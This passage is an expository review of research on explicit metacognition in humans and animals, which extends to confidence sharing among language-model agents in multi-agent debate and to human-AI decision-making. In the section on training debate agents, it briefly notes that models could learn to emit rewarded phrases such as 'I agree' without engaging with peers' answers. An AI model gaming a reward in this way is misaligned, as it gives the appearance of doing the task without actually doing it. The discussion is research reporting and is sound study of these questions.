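- Other animals should lack explicit metacognition.

The experiments on pairs come close to testing the prediction about talk. Pairs who shared only their answers gained nothing in 2010, and pairs who could also share confidence ratings did somewhat better. But banning all conversation stops partners from describing the display as well as from stating their confidence. A proper test would let some partners describe what they saw without saying how sure they were, and let others do the reverse.

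The result would depend heavily on the task, since stating confidence matters less when partners can describe what they saw. Shea and colleagues claim only that some forms of joint action depend on sharing confidence, so they could dismiss an unfavourable result from any single task. Pairs who settled disagreements by pushing a shared handle also did well without talking, so banning talk may not stop people from sharing confidence.

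The evidence on mental load comes from people working alone, and only some kinds of load made their confidence less accurate. If that holds for joint tasks too, the prediction is too broad.

A link with general intelligence would be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Intelligent people do better at most unfamiliar tasks, whether alone or together, so anyone who thinks explicit metacognition serves the individual would expect the same result. Only the prediction about animals bears directly on the evolution of explicit metacognition, because the three predictions about joint tasks concern how people use it today.

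### What animals' choices show

Besides skipping hard trials, animals seek more information before a hard decision or bet less on it afterwards. Shea and colleagues cite experiments on monkeys, rats and pigeons in which the animals' behaviour followed signals in their brains more closely than it followed the stimuli. This suggests that the animals had not just learned which stimuli are hard.

Even so, there are simpler explanations than explicit metacognition, and Dunstone and Caldwell find one by the philosopher Peter Carruthers convincing. On a hard trial, an animal is about equally drawn to both answers, so a third option that has reliably brought a small reward becomes the most attractive. For example, a monkey might have got half a drop of juice on average for choosing either answer on hard trials, but always 0.7 drops for skipping. If it repeats whatever has brought the most juice,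 it will skip without representing its own uncertainty.

Bets placed after a decision are harder to explain this way, but an animal could still learn to bet high whenever an internal signal is strong. Heyes and colleagues describe studies of rodents and monkeys in which researchers temporarily shut down parts of the prefrontal cortex. This changed how well the animals' behaviour distinguished correct decisions from errors, but not how often they were correct. A separate process therefore seems to evaluate the decision. But that process could be automatic, like the one that slows a typist down after an error she hasn't noticed.

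Shea and colleagues propose a test that reverses the usual rewards. After an animal has learned to bet high on decisions that are probably right, the experimenter starts rewarding high bets on decisions that are probably wrong. They expect an animal with explicit metacognition to be able to learn the new rule.

But an animal without explicit metacognition might learn it too. According to their own theory, automatic learning can use any signal in an animal's brain that predicts success, so a rat could gradually learn that a strong signal now means "bet low". Learning it would be stronger evidence of explicit metacognition if the animal switched almost immediately, or if a memory load disrupted its bets but not its decisions.

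The prediction about animals has thus survived so far, but partly because it is hard to refute. Researchers usually identify explicit metacognition by asking people how sure they are, which they can't do with animals.

### Infants and three-year-olds

Young children can take the same kinds of tests as animals, and a few years later they can also answer questions about what they know. Dunstone and Caldwell report that children are sensitive in practice to their own uncertainty from about 20 months. In a study by Goupil and colleagues, for example, infants asked for help selectively when they didn't know the answer. Children usually can't accurately report their own ignorance until years later, which suggests that asking for help or skipping a trial doesn't require explicit metacognition.

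Early competence matters because, as Shea and colleagues point out, an ability that evolved through genetic selection should emerge early and without instruction. An infant has had little time to learn from other people and can't yet follow an explanation of what doubt is. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for implicit metacognition, but they think explicit metacognition builds on it slowly, through learning.

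Until recently, the evidence suggested that children couldn't reliably report their own ignorance until about school age. In the standard test, a child sees several toys and knows that one of them is in a box, but not which one. Many children under six say they know. In an earlier experiment that Meyer and colleagues cite, three- and four-year-olds in this situation were less willing to tell another person what was in the box, but the same children claimed to know when the experimenter asked them directly.

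Meyer and colleagues found explicit judgments at an earlier age in four studies of 195 children. In one version of their hidden-toy task, the child looked through a clear or blurry window before answering a partner. Three-year-olds said they didn't know in 81% of trials with the blurry window and 2% with the clear one. When they correctly admitted ignorance to a partner, about 90% did so when first asked, so they weren't just changing their answer because an adult had asked again.

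These results put explicit metacognition closer to the early age that a genetic account predicts, but they don't show that it develops without instruction. Before the test, the experimenters taught the children that it was acceptable not to know. Most three-year-olds have also spent a year or more talking with adults, who ask questions such as "Are you sure?". Five-year-olds admitted ignorance in only 61% of trials with the blurry window, so the task may measure willingness to say "I don't know" as well as self-knowledge.

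Late emergence wouldn't prove that culture was responsible, either, since adult teeth appear years after birth without any teaching. A better test is whether differences in what children hear predict differences in what they can do. Mothers who talk more about mental states tend to have children who develop mindreading earlier, and Heyes and colleagues predict a similar link between parents' talk about confidence and children's metacognition. Researchers would still have to rule out that parents pass on genes that affect both how they talk and how their children's metacognition develops.

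### Learning to read one's own mind

The team led by Heyes includes four of the six people who wrote the 2014 paper. Under their cultural origins hypothesis, people learn explicit metacognition largely from one another. On this account, people have to learn to tell metacognitive feelings apart from other feelings, to work out what those feelings mean, and to communicate them.

The first part is harder than it sounds because people can confuse different feelings, such as fear of a bear and doubt about whether there is a bear. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face slightly changed people's confidence in an unrelated visual judgment. In another, a beta blocker, which can dampen bodily arousal, made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

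Adults can help by giving different feelings different names. A coach may tell an athlete that she is "keyed up", so that she doesn't think her excitement means she is unprepared. Heyes and colleagues suggest that even peek-a-boo may help, because a child hears different words when she can see a face and when she can't. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence that the game improves metacognition.

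People must also learn what a feeling means. A face or a sentence that is easy to process often seems familiar or true, which can mislead. In one study, people looked at photographs of faces and later tried to recognise them. Brighter lighting during the recognition test made them less accurate but more confident. Someone who learns that good lighting can make them feel more confident can give that feeling less weight.

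The least controversial part of the hypothesis is that people have to learn how to communicate confidence, since they plainly learn words and gestures from others. But Heyes and colleagues point out that researchers often forget this when they compare groups. If finance professionals report more confidence than other people, they may feel surer, or they may just work in a profession where people are expected to sound sure.

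### Can people teach each other metacognition?

Experiments show that people can learn to reinterpret a feeling of ease. Researchers made true statements hard to read, for example by reducing the contrast between text and background, and made false ones easy to read. Participants began to treat ease as a sign that a statement was false. In other experiments, novel items were easy to process and familiar ones were hard, and participants came to associate ease with novelty.

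Heyes and colleagues regard this as cultural learning, because an experimenter arranged what the participants experienced. But people could presumably have learned the same lesson without an experimenter, if false statements had happened to be easier to read. The experiments show that the meaning of a feeling isn't fixed, but not that people usually learn it from others.

Classroom studies are better evidence, because the teachers explicitly passed on what they knew. Teachers in the United States and Europe trained pupils to set goals, question themselves and interpret the feeling that something is hard to process. The training improved pupils' learning in reading and mathematics, and some studies found that it also improved their metacognitive sensitivity. Teachers may also pass on these skills unintentionally. Pupils whose teachers often used language that encouraged self-monitoring were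 more aware of their own thinking and more likely to use reading strategies on their own. This is only a correlation, and good teachers probably help their pupils in other ways too.

If people learn a general skill, it should carry over to other tasks. Heyes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Carpenter and colleagues that gave people feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task. Their calibration improved in that task and in a memory task.

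However, calibration can improve without any gain in metacognitive sensitivity. Someone who is right 70% of the time and usually says "85%" could learn to lower all her ratings by 15 points. If she was equally overconfident about her memory, she would become better calibrated on both tasks, but her ratings would separate her correct answers from her errors no better than before.

Meditation, which Buddhists have taught for over 2,500 years, provides some evidence that a cultural tradition can improve metacognitive sensitivity itself. In one study, researchers randomly assigned people to training in mindfulness meditation or advice on nutrition. The meditation group later showed greater metacognitive sensitivity in a memory task.

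None of these studies started with people who lacked explicit metacognition. They show that teaching can improve it, but teaching can also improve abilities that people mostly inherit through their genes, such as running.

### From cultural learning to cultural selection

Heyes and colleagues also claim that cultural selection helped shape explicit metacognition. Cultural learning happens whenever one person acquires knowledge or a skill from another. Cultural selection requires that people have different versions of a skill, that learners pick up their teachers' version, and that some versions spread because they work better.

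Heyes (2018), in *Enquire within*, contrasts cultural selection with genetic selection and intelligent design by human minds, which can also make behaviour well suited to its environment. Cultural selection doesn't require anyone to understand why a practice works. It might explain, for example, how people came to prepare cycad seeds by long procedures that remove invisible poisons.

Metacognitive habits could spread in the same way. Suppose some families teach their children to check any answer that comes too easily, while others don't. If the cautious children make better decisions, other people may copy them, or trust them and learn from them. The habit could then become common even if nobody compared the two ways of raising children.

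The classroom programmes don't show that cultural selection has happened, because educators designed them. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence for cultural selection than for cultural learning, and they propose ways to test it. For example, researchers could train some people on a perceptual task and then have them work on a memory task with untrained partners. If the partners' metacognitive sensitivity improved, the skill would have passed to a second "generation". People with better metacognition should also be better at teaching it, since otherwise good versions would be no more likely to spread than others.

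The coordination hypothesis helps explain why people would teach metacognition. If Dina and Emil make decisions together, Dina benefits when Emil gets better at judging how sure to be, so she has a reason to teach him. But parents also want their children to do well at tasks they will do alone, so this teaching could spread even if people never shared their confidence.

### Differences between cultures

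If genetic selection produced explicit metacognition, Shea and colleagues would expect it to vary little across cultures. By 2020 it was clear that people's average confidence does vary. For instance, students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand expressed more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But this is a difference in bias, and Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on metacognitive sensitivity.

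Later studies have begun to fill this gap. *Isolating cultural contributions to metacognition* compared students in Beijing and London who were matched for income, demographics and general intelligence. The Chinese students were better at evaluating their own perceptual decisions, and the difference appeared in how the two groups processed information after making an error.

A cultural difference may appear even before school. Kim, Senju and colleagues (2021), in *Memory monitoring and control in Japanese and German preschoolers*, found that both groups were more confident about items they remembered correctly and used their confidence to decide how to sort the items. But the Japanese children's sorting matched the accuracy of their memories more closely.

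Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman (2023), in *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, asked adults from China, Israel, and Europe and North America to find geometric shapes hidden in silhouettes. The European and North American group was the most overconfident, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones least well. But the Chinese group spent the most time on the problems and solved the most. Confidence usually distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better when people find a task easier, so some of the difference may be due to performance or effort.

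In all three studies, participants in a European or Western group monitored themselves less accurately than those in an East Asian group. Heyes and colleagues argue that genetic selection is unlikely to have produced such differences in the time available. Comparing the children of Chinese migrants in London with people who grew up in Beijing would help separate the effects of upbringing from those of ancestry.

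Even if upbringing explains all of these differences, the basic ability might still be inherited in every group. The Japanese and German children, for example, had much in common. All these groups also live in countries where nearly everyone goes to school. A harder test of the cultural hypothesis would be to study a society with little formal teaching, especially one where people rarely discuss how sure they are.

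### Twins

Twin studies offer another way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, two things make twins similar: the genes they share, and the environment they share, such as their parents, home and school. If *h*² is the proportion of the differences between people that is due to genes, and *c*² the proportion due to shared environment, the correlations between twins should be

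*r*(identical) = *h*² + *c*²

*r*(fraternal) = *h*²/2 + *c*²

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives *h*². If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.45, genes explain 10% of the differences between people and shared environment explains 40%. The remaining 50% comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error.

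*Distinct Origins of Two-order Hierarchical Cognitive Abilities in Human Adults* used twins to study metacognition and mindreading. Genes were the main influence on how well people performed the underlying tasks, but shared environment mattered more than genes for how well they monitored their own performance or judged other people's minds. PsyPost's *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics* reports that the study included 65 pairs of identical twins and 55 of fraternal twins from a Chinese database.

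The cultural origins hypothesis predicts this, but the sample was small. With that many pairs, the 10% in the example above would have a margin of error of about 56 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. Measures of metacognitive sensitivity are also unreliable from one session to the next, which makes twin studies less precise.

A more basic problem is that twin studies explain why people differ in an ability, not why they have it at all. Genes give humans ten fingers, but many people with fewer have lost them in accidents. Conversely, reading is a cultural invention, but genes explain much of the variation in reading skill among children who all go to school. Heyes and colleagues point out that genes could also affect metacognition indirectly. For example, some children may be born more attentive to other people and so learn more from them.

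### Conversation

The coordination hypothesis focuses on people who compare what they have seen or decided. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* suggests that talking itself may have created the need for explicit metacognition. Conversation runs smoothly only if people notice when they haven't understood something and let the speaker know. A listener might say "Huh?", ask "Which bank?" or nod to show she is following.

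On this account, our ancestors, like other great apes, had at least a basic ability to interpret others' minds. That ability had to change substantially before people could use it efficiently to interpret their own minds, and the demands of conversation probably drove part of the change. The new capacities could have spread through genes, cultural learning or, more likely, both.

This is also a theory about coordination, but in it people share whether they have understood each other. Emil can ask "Which bank?" without estimating the probability that he is right about anything. The ability to report confidence in a perception could have come later, as an extension of the ability to report confusion.

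One advantage of this account is that people in all societies converse every day, while they make joint decisions about uncertain evidence less often. People everywhere also seem to clear up misunderstandings in similar ways. This could mean that they share a genetic basis for doing so, or that every society has found the same solution to the same problem.

But conversation may not require explicit metacognition often enough to support the account. People typically reply within a few tenths of a second, which leaves little time for deliberate self-assessment. An automatic feeling of confusion could be enough to prompt "Huh?". Explaining exactly what one has misunderstood is more likely to require explicit metacognition.

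### Cumulative culture

Many animals learn from one another, but cumulative culture, in which knowledge and skills improve over generations, seems to be unique to humans. Dunstone and Caldwell reviewed the idea that explicit metacognition made it possible. Insects, fish and bats copy others selectively, for example by copying the majority. Dunstone and Caldwell describe Heyes' comparison of these animals to planets, which follow laws of motion without representing them. People can know the rules they follow. Someone who consciously follows the rule "ask whoever knows most about boats" can drop it when the local expert turns out to be wrong.

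Dunstone and Caldwell distinguish four ways in which explicit metacognition might help. One is understanding other people's minds, which would count as mindreading under a narrower definition of metacognition.

| | Helps people learn | Helps people inform others |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what one knows | Seeking information when it is needed | Saying how sure one is |
| Knowing what others know | Choosing a well-informed person to copy | Adapting a lesson to the pupil |

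The experiments on pairs provide some evidence that people benefit from saying how sure they are. There is also some evidence about adapting lessons to the learner. When three- to five-year-olds taught a game to puppets, the older children were better at addressing each puppet's particular mistakes. But Dunstone and Caldwell knew of no experiment on whether an explicit understanding of what others know makes people better at choosing whom to copy.

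People can benefit from seeking information when they need it, even if they never tell anyone how sure they are. A novice skier who watches an expert can see what is possible, but she must compare her own movements with what she saw and practise until they match. The example comes from her culture, but explicit metacognition may help her learn from it on her own. This fits Dunstone and Caldwell's view of explicit metacognition as a general-purpose tool.

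The purpose of explicit metacognition is therefore a separate issue from how people acquire it. Pupils who learn from a teacher to monitor their own reading have acquired a skill through culture, but they may use it mostly alone. Conversely, an ability to share confidence could have evolved through genetic selection. Evidence that people learn metacognition from one another is therefore not in itself evidence that they needed it to coordinate.

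Culture could have produced explicit metacognition even if explicit metacognition made cumulative culture possible. Many species have simple traditions, so early humans could have learned from one another before their culture became cumulative. Slightly better self-assessment could then have improved what they taught, and better teaching could have improved the next generation's self-assessment.

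Genes may have changed too. The standard example of genes and culture evolving together is the ability of many adults to digest milk, which spread genetically in populations that had taken up dairying. Similarly, once people began teaching their children to recognise and report doubt, children who learned this easily may have had an advantage. Genetic selection could then have favoured traits that made this easier to learn, such as close attention to other people or more working memory.

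## Do language-model agents decide better when they share confidence?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or fragment of a word, and engineers often have several copies of one discuss a question. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiments on pairs by Bahrami and colleagues as a reason to have the copies tell each other how sure they are. Copies that exchange only text can't convey confidence through voice or posture, so they have to put it into words or numbers.

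### One round of debate

A language-model agent is a language model that follows instructions and works through a task in steps, often using tools for things like running code or sending messages. In multi-agent debate, the agents usually just answer questions.

Suppose five agents must choose between A, B, C and D. Each first writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the others' responses. Even copies of the same model can disagree, because the model generates its words partly at random. Say three answer B and two answer C. In the next round, each agent reconsiders the question after receiving its own response and the other four. One of the three may find a mistake in its arithmetic and switch to C, which now leads by three to two. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

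Debate often fails to beat a simple vote on the opening answers, which takes much less computation. Zhu and colleagues build on an explanation by Choi and colleagues, who model each agent as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen. If 60% of the balls in each urn stand for the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers will be right, and 60% of the new balls will stand for the right answer. The agents influence each other, but their average chance of being right stays at 60%.

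Confidence can change this. Suppose agents weight each answer by the confidence that comes with it, adding 0.8 of a ball for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one. If 60% of answers are right, the right answers supply 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.24), or two-thirds, of the added weight. If each urn started with ten balls, one round would raise the average chance of being right from 60% to about 62%.

In this urn model, debate helps whenever right answers tend to come with more confidence and agents give confident answers more weight. On questions like Koriat's misleading items, where people were more confident in the wrong answer, the same process would make agents less accurate. The model also leaves out the arguments agents exchange, which might help an agent find a mistake regardless of how confident anyone is.

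### Three ways to obtain confidence

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had agents add a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each answer. This works with any model, but the scores tend to be too high and to bunch together. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates between two models about cause and effect, neither model gave a confidence below 60%.

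Engineers can also read confidence from the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. Lin and Hooi multiply the probabilities of an answer's *n* parts and take the *n*th root, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores. For two parts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This method requires access to the probabilities, which also depend on how common a phrase is. To correct for this, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, subtract a baseline, the log-probability of the same answer when the model isn't given the real question.

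The third way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 70%. Ten samples take ten times the computation of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Zhu and colleagues gave hard questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the confidence each model stated with how often its sampled answers agreed. On a measure of metacognitive sensitivity that runs from 0.5 to 1, stated confidence scored 0.64 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen, while agreement across samples scored about 0.85 for both.

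However they obtain a model's confidence, engineers can recalibrate it using questions whose answers they know. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 95%, they can replace the 95 with a 70 before other agents see it. The corrected number incorporates a track record that the engineers supplied, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the original number reflected any self-knowledge.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

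Zhu and colleagues instead trained the models to state better numbers, using reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely in future. If the model reports confidence *c*, its reward is proportional to log *c* when the answer is right and log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. This is the logarithmic score. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

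*p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is zero only when *c* equals *p*. Reporting the true chance therefore earns the most on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the natural logarithm gives these scores:

| Reported confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.76 |
| 99% | −1.39 |

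The Brier score also rewards accurate reports, but it penalises a confident error by at most 1. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, and an agent that reported 100% confidence and was wrong would lose infinitely many points. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by converting the agents' 0-to-10 ratings into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Before this training, the researchers showed the model examples in which the target confidence was the agreement across samples. They then had to choose hard questions for the reinforcement learning, because on easy ones the model was usually right and reported a 10, which left little difference between responses to learn from. Training raised the metacognitive sensitivity of the stated numbers to 0.76 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen, still below what repeated sampling achieved.

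A second stage trained agents to revise their answers after seeing the answers and confidence of others, with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. At first, the agents learned to give only a final answer without discussing the other responses, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". That may have encouraged real engagement, but a model can also learn to produce the phrases without using what the others wrote.

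### What did the confidence add?

Zhu and colleagues ran debates with five agents and five turns on six sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Averaged over the six sets, the accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote on the opening answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
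| Varied opening answers, training without a confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied opening answers, confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with confidence training beat ordinary debate by 4 to 5 points, but part of that gain could come simply from training the agents. The last two rows are a better comparison because both start from a deliberately varied selection of opening answers and use agents trained to pick the best answer after seeing the others. Adding the confidence reward raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. These differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

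The comparison with voting is also uneven, because five agents that each respond five times produce 25 responses, while a vote on their opening answers needs only five. A vote among 25 independent answers would be a fairer baseline.

Lin and Hooi provide another estimate, from debates between two different models with and without confidence scores. If the agents still disagreed at the end, the system chose an answer at random when there were no scores and chose the more confident agent's answer when there were. Some of the system's improvement could therefore come from this rule rather than the discussion. But each agent's own final answers also became more accurate in all 16 combinations of agent, partner and question set, by about 3 points on average. Seeing calibrated confidence apparently helped the agents decide when to change their minds.

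Elahi and colleagues didn't find that gain in the smaller models they tested. In their version of Lin and Hooi's method, adding confidence to debate changed the results by less than a point on each of five tasks. With or without confidence, debate did worse than a single agent on four of them. Elahi and colleagues allowed only one exchange, and most of their tasks were ambiguous, such as identifying hate speech. Confidence may be more useful when one agent has a clearly better argument.

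Two other studies tested whether debate works better than thinking longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model either debate or revise their answers alone. The debating agents processed 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text and were no more accurate. On up to 32% of questions in some tests, the agents produced the right answer but it lost the final vote.

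*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three agents with a vote on their opening answers and with "reflection", in which the agents reconsidered just as often without seeing each other's responses. Debate beat the opening vote by 1.2 percentage points on two models, Qwen and Gemma. The 0.5-point gain on a third, Llama, could have been chance. Debate clearly beat reflection only on Llama, and that was because reflecting alone had made Llama worse.

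These agents didn't exchange confidence scores, so the study can't show what confidence adds. It does show that there may be little gain to explain once agents have the same number of turns. A better test would give every group the same computation and show the agents either real confidence scores, scores shuffled between questions, or none. If only the real scores helped, the gain would have to come from the information in them, because the shuffled scores would look just as persuasive.

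### Combining two agents' confidence

Even when sharing confidence doesn't improve an answer, it can help a user decide whether to rely on that answer. Elahi and colleagues studied this with 30 combinations of a model pair and a task. Each of the two agents gives an answer and states its confidence before the debate, then does so again after reading the other's reasoning. Their main method first chooses between each agent's two answers, using the new one only if the agent's confidence has risen by more than a set threshold.

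The method then combines the two remaining answers by adding their log-odds, as in confidence-weighted voting. Suppose one agent is 80% sure and the other 70%. If they agree, the combined odds are 4 × 2.33, or 90% confidence. If they disagree, the system follows the first agent, with odds of 4 / 2.33, or 63% confidence.

This treats the agents' evidence as independent, which it isn't when they have read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount, which they fit to questions with known answers. The median discount was 0.65, and in 118 of 120 cases the discount was below 1. A discount of 0.65 would lower the 90% in the example to 81% and the 63% to 59%. Discounting doesn't change which answer is chosen, but it roughly halves the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

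This discount is about right for two language models that have just read each other's arguments. A similar discount made human groups underconfident when they judged coloured disks, because each member had seen different evidence.

The effect on answers was small and mixed. Compared with the better single agent, the method changed a standard accuracy score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, depending on the task. Confidence estimates improved more consistently. When the system discarded its least confident answers, the rest were more accurate than with a single agent or ordinary debate. Combining confidence without debate worked less well, so the debate supplied some useful information.

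A system can also use confidence to decide when to skip debate. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and worsened 236. When the first agent was unsure, debate improved 54 and worsened 41. When it was very sure, 62% of the changes made the classification worse. Debating only the most uncertain 14% of cases kept most of the benefit of discussion where it was needed and avoided most of the computation.

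### Agreement on errors

Debate changed the agents' rate of agreement much more than their accuracy. Batra and colleagues found that all three agents gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reflection. When the agents started split two to one and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

In longer debates, the agents lost almost all their independence. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters the agents were worth by applying the formula for correlated experts to their successes and failures. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. Three agents that had reflected alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. A user who sees three agents agree after a long debate therefore learns little more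 than she would from one agent.

The agents often settled on a new answer before they had written any reasons for it. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' responses. Among agents that would go on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one. In reflection, the figure was 13% to 35%. The arguments the agents read also influenced them, and on Qwen did so more than the bare answers. But much of the reasoning the agents then wrote seems to have justified a choice they had already made.

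The agents did respond to information about reliability. When a message came with a description of its source, the source's track record influenced them more than its status. A professor with a poor record persuaded them less than a source with no description. This is encouraging, given the equality bias in human pairs. It also suggests that agents could use track records to interpret each other's confidence, though Batra and colleagues didn't test that combination.

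### Yielding to a wrong majority

Researchers measure conformity directly by writing the other agents' responses themselves. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) had four small models answer a question, showed them answers from six invented peers, and asked again. The models abandoned a right answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were divided and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

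This asymmetry may arise partly because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, which a model might need more to correct a mistake than to doubt a right answer. The models differed widely, with six wrong peers overturning 96% of Qwen's right answers but only 18% of Gemma's.

Some apparent conformity may have little to do with other agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeated a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Models gave up a right answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. Repetition alone can therefore strongly sway a model, which is a serious weakness in a debate among copies of one model, because they are likely to repeat the same mistake.

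Other tests have found much less conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. Without step-by-step reasoning, conformity fell to 4.2% when the researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green". An agent that discounts a message because of an arbitrary label will sometimes resist an error, but it would presumably resist a correction too.

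An agent that adopts its peers' answer may still hold information that the answer doesn't reflect. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" A model has to connect the church with Spain to reach Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Invented peers then all answer "Rome". Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity just before it answered again. In three of four models, agents that switched to the peers' answer still represented the original country (here, Spain) much more strongly than an unrelated one.

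This doesn't show that the agents privately believed the original answer, because they also represented the country behind the peers' answer. But it does mean a vote after the debate can miss dissent that an earlier vote would have counted. As with human partners who match each other's confidence, the remedy may be to record each agent's answer and confidence before it sees anyone else's.

### Confidence during debate

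Debate can also distort the confidence that agents report. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. The two sides' estimates should add up to about 100%, so the average should be about 50%. The actual average was 72.9% after the first speech and rose to 83.3% by the last. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%.

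These were older models arguing for assigned sides, which may encourage a one-sided view. Results from cooperative debates are more mixed. The two models in *CRAwDAD* became much more confident once they agreed, and both were more easily persuaded by confident arguments. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges became 3.3 to 4.7 points less confident after reading a debate between others. Discussion among the judges then raised their confidence slightly. When the judges were all copies of one model, their confidence after this discussion no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

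Whether confidence still tracks accuracy matters more than whether average confidence changes. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with whether they were right (0.10). Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. An agent in such a debate would gain little or nothing by giving more weight to the most confident agents.

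Agents may need better evidence. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined thousands of debates that ended in a wrong answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in a comparison group of successful debates, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Letting agents look up information cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

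### When no agent checks the whole

Teams of agents increasingly divide up work as well as debate answers, and a team that divides up work can fail even if each agent is right about its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

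Agents worked either alone or in teams of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

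Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Psychologists know this tendency from studies of bystanders in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Across the models, the advantage of single agents fell from 24 percentage points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

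Letting the agents communicate more, through group chats and reviews of each other's work, often didn't close the gap. The most reliable fix combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent that had to check the whole program and could change any part of it.

The study shows a limit to what sharing confidence can do, although it didn't measure confidence. Even if each of the eight agents correctly reported that it was sure of its own part, the program could still miss most of the patients. Someone has to ask how reliable the whole program is, and an agent that notices a problem needs the authority to act on it.

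## Do people decide better when an AI system states its confidence?

In many uses of AI, a person makes the final decision. A doctor who reads a language model's diagnosis has to decide whether to believe it, much as Emil has to decide whether to believe Dina. If the model also gives its confidence, the doctor might know when to follow the diagnosis and when to rely on her own judgment. Researchers use a demanding test for two people, which is whether the pair does better than its better member. When a person and an AI system pass this test, researchers call it complementarity.

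Complementarity, where a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone, is rare. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), a large body of earlier experiments, including those in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, typically found no such gain. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that AI advice tends to improve people's own decisions. But someone can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI would alone.

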